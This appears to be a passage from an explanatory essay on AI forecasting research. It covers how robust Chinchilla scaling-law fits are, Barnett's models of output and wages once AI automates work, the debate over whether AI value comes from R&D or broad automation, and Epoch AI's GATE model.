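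DeepMind's practical advice has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes printed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by the models' designs. They refitted the law with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by a constant shifted the ratio but kept it steady as compute grew, while adding a constant to every size made the ratio change as compute grew.

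Those experiments are less reassuring for the Direct Approach. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters per model, E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90, a spread nearly 40 times the reducible loss at the 10,000-token threshold. A parameter miscount like this could come from something as ordinary as whether researchers include the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

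Better experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters can barely separate the effects of size and data, because the two penalties then shrink at almost the same rate. DeepMind's runs covered ratios from 0.04 to 341 and easily passed the paper's test for sufficient variety. The standard error of B is still large, so passing the test doesn't guarantee precise constants.

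Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this imprecision affects extrapolation. They ran the standard fitting procedure on four datasets, one containing 123 of the Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI had extracted. For each dataset, they searched for other sets of constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

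Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had again missed the best fit, by 2% to 180% on their measure of error. Better optimization doesn't always solve the problem, though. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were almost equally close to the best possible one but gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold at 300 times the range of the data. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further, by a factor of two billion.

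## What would automating work do to economic output and wages?

Barnett also studied what the economy would look like after transformative AI arrives. He considered one case in which machines do all remote work but robots lag behind, and another in which AGI can do physical work too. His results in both cases depend mostly on what stays scarce once machine labor is plentiful.

### If machines did all remote work

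To estimate how much work the first case covers, Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the job tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. In his essay for Epoch AI, he reported that it labeled 34% of tasks as remote. These tasks are scattered across the economy, and only 13% of occupations had all of their top five tasks labeled remote. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of jobs, which pay 46% of US wages, entirely from home.

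Barnett gave remote work a weight of 34% in his production function and multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, which tens of billions of digital workers might achieve. He also assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person tasks. This would add 17% of the workforce to the 66% already doing such tasks, increasing the number of in-person workers by 26%.

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and output starting at 1, his formula becomes

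Y = 1 / (0.34/r + 0.66/n)

where r and n are the multiples by which remote and in-person work grow. As r rises, the first term vanishes. If nobody changed jobs, output could never exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.52. The workers who move raise n to 1.26 and the ceiling to about 1.9. Other elasticities give very different answers (the figures are a new calculation from Barnett's assumptions):

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times |
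|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

Barnett treated an elasticity of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound and thought 10 more realistic. He expected output to more than double, considered a tenfold rise probable and did not rule out a hundredfold one. Doubling output over a decade requires growth of just over 7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires more than 25%. Using an elasticity of 4 instead of 10 makes little difference here.

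His main evidence for a high elasticity came from the pandemic. About a third of American workers suddenly went remote, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett reasoned that output should have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave him an elasticity of 12.9, but he told readers not to trust that number. He also used the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor as a guide, which a review of 682 estimates suggests is near 4 after correcting for publication bias.

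Barnett acknowledged two weaknesses. GDP may have missed a drop in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video. And perhaps people who began working from home kept doing the same tasks, which had never required an office. The pandemic would then be evidence that many tasks are remote, but weak evidence on whether remote tasks can replace the others. Barnett thought his conclusion would still hold, since a larger remote share gives AI more to automate. But the second weakness greatly affects the size of the gain. If half of all work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, his formula would cap output at three times its starting level, far below the 30-fold or 300-fold gains in the table's last row.

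According to a published reply, the tasks that moved online were also the easiest to move, and government stimulus propped up output during the shift. Another objection in the reply is that an elasticity measured today might not hold after a thousandfold change. In its example, an economy has two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Customers switch easily between the two products, but neither industry can replace its in-person workers. When remote labor becomes cheap, spending shifts to accounting and output soars. Eventually accounting makes up nearly all output, but it still needs some in-person work, so growth stalls. In one version, the elasticity starts at about 10 and output levels off at 2.3 times its original level.

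That version uses numbers chosen to make the point, and in another version output still rises 50-fold. Even so, the example undermines the inference from pandemic data to a 300-fold gain. Predicting a doubling looks much safer, but that could also be wrong if the true elasticity is below 0.5, as some estimates of how industries use each other's products suggest.

### Research or ordinary jobs?

The calculation above holds technology fixed, so it leaves out what digital workers might discover. Several heads of AI companies expect discovery to be AI's greatest contribution, but Erdil and Barnett disagreed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

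Erdil and Barnett started with US labor productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research contributed around 0.2 percentage points of this, and they credited public research with about as much, reasoning that its wider benefits make up for its smaller scale. Together, the two account for roughly 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. A machine that could do both research and other work would therefore create most of its value outside research.

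AI research could be an exception, because better software could do the research that leads to still better software. Erdil and Barnett replied that such research also needs compute for experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. If the same figure applied to research effort and compute, with equal weight on each, even unlimited effort on a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about fivefold. They acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for AI research. If it were 1 or more, there would be no such limit.

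They also claimed that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling samples, running equipment or directing a study. They argued that a system that could do all of this could already do most other jobs.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI research doesn't involve handling toxic samples. The main rebuttal is that AI research might be automated early, for several reasons. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them pays even if the machines cost a lot to run. Bad ideas do little harm when one good idea can make up for many failures, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations stand in the way. AI companies also understand this job better than any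 other and own records of how their staff do it.

Evidence from late 2026 favors the rebuttal. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing use and staffing for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

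Ordinary work has changed much less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment were small and mixed. So AI has noticeably sped up research in at least one leading company before any broad wave of automation, the reverse of the order Erdil and Barnett expected. They can still say that people have not handed over the whole job of research. The evidence so far is also consistent with their compute limit, since a doubling is well within a fivefold ceiling. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

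None of this shows that research is worth more than broad automation. So far, neither has added much to measured output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Most of the equipment is imported, which keeps the figure low. His estimate covers the extra spending but not any gains from work that AI does, and he called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

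In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he expected US productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5%, output per hour grows by 28% in a decade. Barnett's doubling assumes that all remote work has been automated, which Furman's forecast does not, so both could be right.

### GATE

The essays treat the supply of digital workers as given. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) presents Epoch AI's larger model, in which that supply depends on investment. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the compute left for running models determines how many digital workers do them. Their work raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. In the model, investment follows the path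 that is best for consumers over the long run.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's own model, requires an elasticity of substitution below 1 between labor tasks and uses about 0.61 by default. In Barnett's remote-work formula, that value would cap output at about 2.4 times its starting level, so GATE's default is much closer to his pessimistic case. Output in GATE can still keep growing because machines automate more tasks over time.

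The model leaves out wages, prices, shortages of training data, and any effect of AI on research outside AI itself. It doesn't separate physical from mental work, and displaced workers either all find new tasks or all leave the labor force. According to its appendix, Erdil started the project and Barnett contributed to the writing and the parameter settings.

### Wages after AGI

For wages, Barnett worked with a simpler formula. In Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, output depends on technology A, labor L, capital K and land W:

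Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Since AGI can do any job, each machine worker counts as additional labor. The wage, labor's marginal product, is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

If labor and capital both grow by a factor s while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of s^(a−1) × s^b, which equals s^(−c). For example, if a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a hundredfold rise in labor and capital multiplies the wage by 100^(−0.1), or 0.63, a fall of 37%. Technology would have to improve by 58% to offset this. If only labor grew a hundredfold, the wage would fall by 84%. Barnett thought capital could lag behind labor for a while, because chips multiply faster than, say, railroads.

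With these numbers, limited land would lower wages only slowly as labor and capital grow. Without technical progress, labor and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages by 90%. Wages would fall faster if land were harder to replace than this formula assumes.

Barnett expected new technology to more than offset the scarcity of land at first, perhaps for many years after AGI. But technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding machines pushes wages down. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at subsistence level, because starvation would shrink the workforce. With AGI, wages can keep falling until they only just cover the cost of running a machine.

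He put the chance of wages below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The 20-year figure is hard to reconcile with his expectation that wages would probably hold up for years after AGI. In 2023 his median date for transformative AI was 2045, and AGI is a stricter standard. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, a 1 in 3 chance of a wage crash by then would mean that a crash quickly followed in two thirds of the cases where AGI arrived by that date. The two views could be consistent if he had come to think AGI would arrive much sooner.

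Barnett argued that people could earn too little to live on even if, as a common reassurance has it, they will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain can be too small. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 loaves of bread or 100 chairs, while a person can make one loaf or half a chair. Machines give up ten loaves for each chair they make, so a chair sells for about ten loaves. The person can then earn about five loaves an hour by making chairs, compared with one by baking. But if an hour's share of food and rent costs eight loaves, five isn't enough to live on.

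He was still broadly optimistic about welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity, though he did not rule out that they might lose their property through expropriation or revolution. Laws protecting human jobs, or customers who prefer human service, could also keep wages up.

One critic objected to counting AI as labor, arguing that machines have been capital throughout the industrial era and that more capital has raised wages. The critic expected AI to take over different jobs at different speeds, while people moved up to directing teams of machines, then to running companies and finally to owning them. This is plausible for the years before AGI, but it doesn't rebut the argument about AGI, which by definition could also do the directing. The critic also found it absurd to worry about wages in a civilization that has reached the limits of technology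 and can meet every need. Barnett and the critic largely agree on that point, which is about welfare.

Another analysis asked exactly which assumptions make wages fall. Its simplest cases treat robots as capital, K, alongside human labor, L. Here L is 1, and K rises from 1 to 100:

| How machines and people combine | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace people but still help them a little | (√K + √L)² | rises from 2 to 11 |
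| Machines replace people perfectly | K + L | stays at 1 |
| Machines replace people perfectly and land is scarce | √(K + L) | falls by 86% |

Full automation is therefore not enough to lower wages in these examples. Wages fall when machines are close substitutes for people and returns to scale are decreasing. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and the remaining disagreement is over how likely they are. According to the analysis, decreasing returns are a weak force today because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. In the same analysis, wages can also fall without any shortage of land if factories without people become so productive that investors move capital out of the tools that human workers use.

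In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) disputes the role of land more directly. In his model, compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and a worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, but total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If their combined wages outside the zone were lower than the value of that output, moving them into it would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Individual workers can still lose, especially when a breakthrough suddenly automates the last task that needed their skills.

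Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or other finite resources. He expects AGI to make such resources more plentiful. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. That would help people who own land, but someone who owns nothing and lives by working could still end up where Barnett predicts.
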